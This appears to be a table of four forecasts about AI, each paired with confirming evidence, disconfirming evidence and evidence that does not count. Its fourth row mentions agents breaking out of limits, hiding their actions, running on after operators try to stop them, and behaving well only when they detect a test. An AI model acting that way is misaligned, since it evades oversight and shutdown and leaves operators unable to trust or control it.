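| 1. Effects take decades | Very capable agents are on sale for ten years and national productivity growth hardly changes | Productivity growth doubles in several large economies within five years | A benchmark record, or the number of people who have tried AI |
| 2. People adapt | Pupils and junior staff who trained with AI do as well as others when it is taken away | Professionals who use AI every day get worse at catching its mistakes | Users' opinions of how much they have learned |
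| 3. Alarm is weak evidence | Most specific, dated warnings fail, in a list compiled before anyone knew the results | Such warnings come true more often than the sceptics' forecasts | The amount of worried news coverage |
| 4. Humans keep control | More capable agents break out of ordinary limits less often, in tests they can't recognise | Each generation hides its actions better, or agents keep running after operators try to stop them | An agent that obeys when it can tell that someone is testing it |
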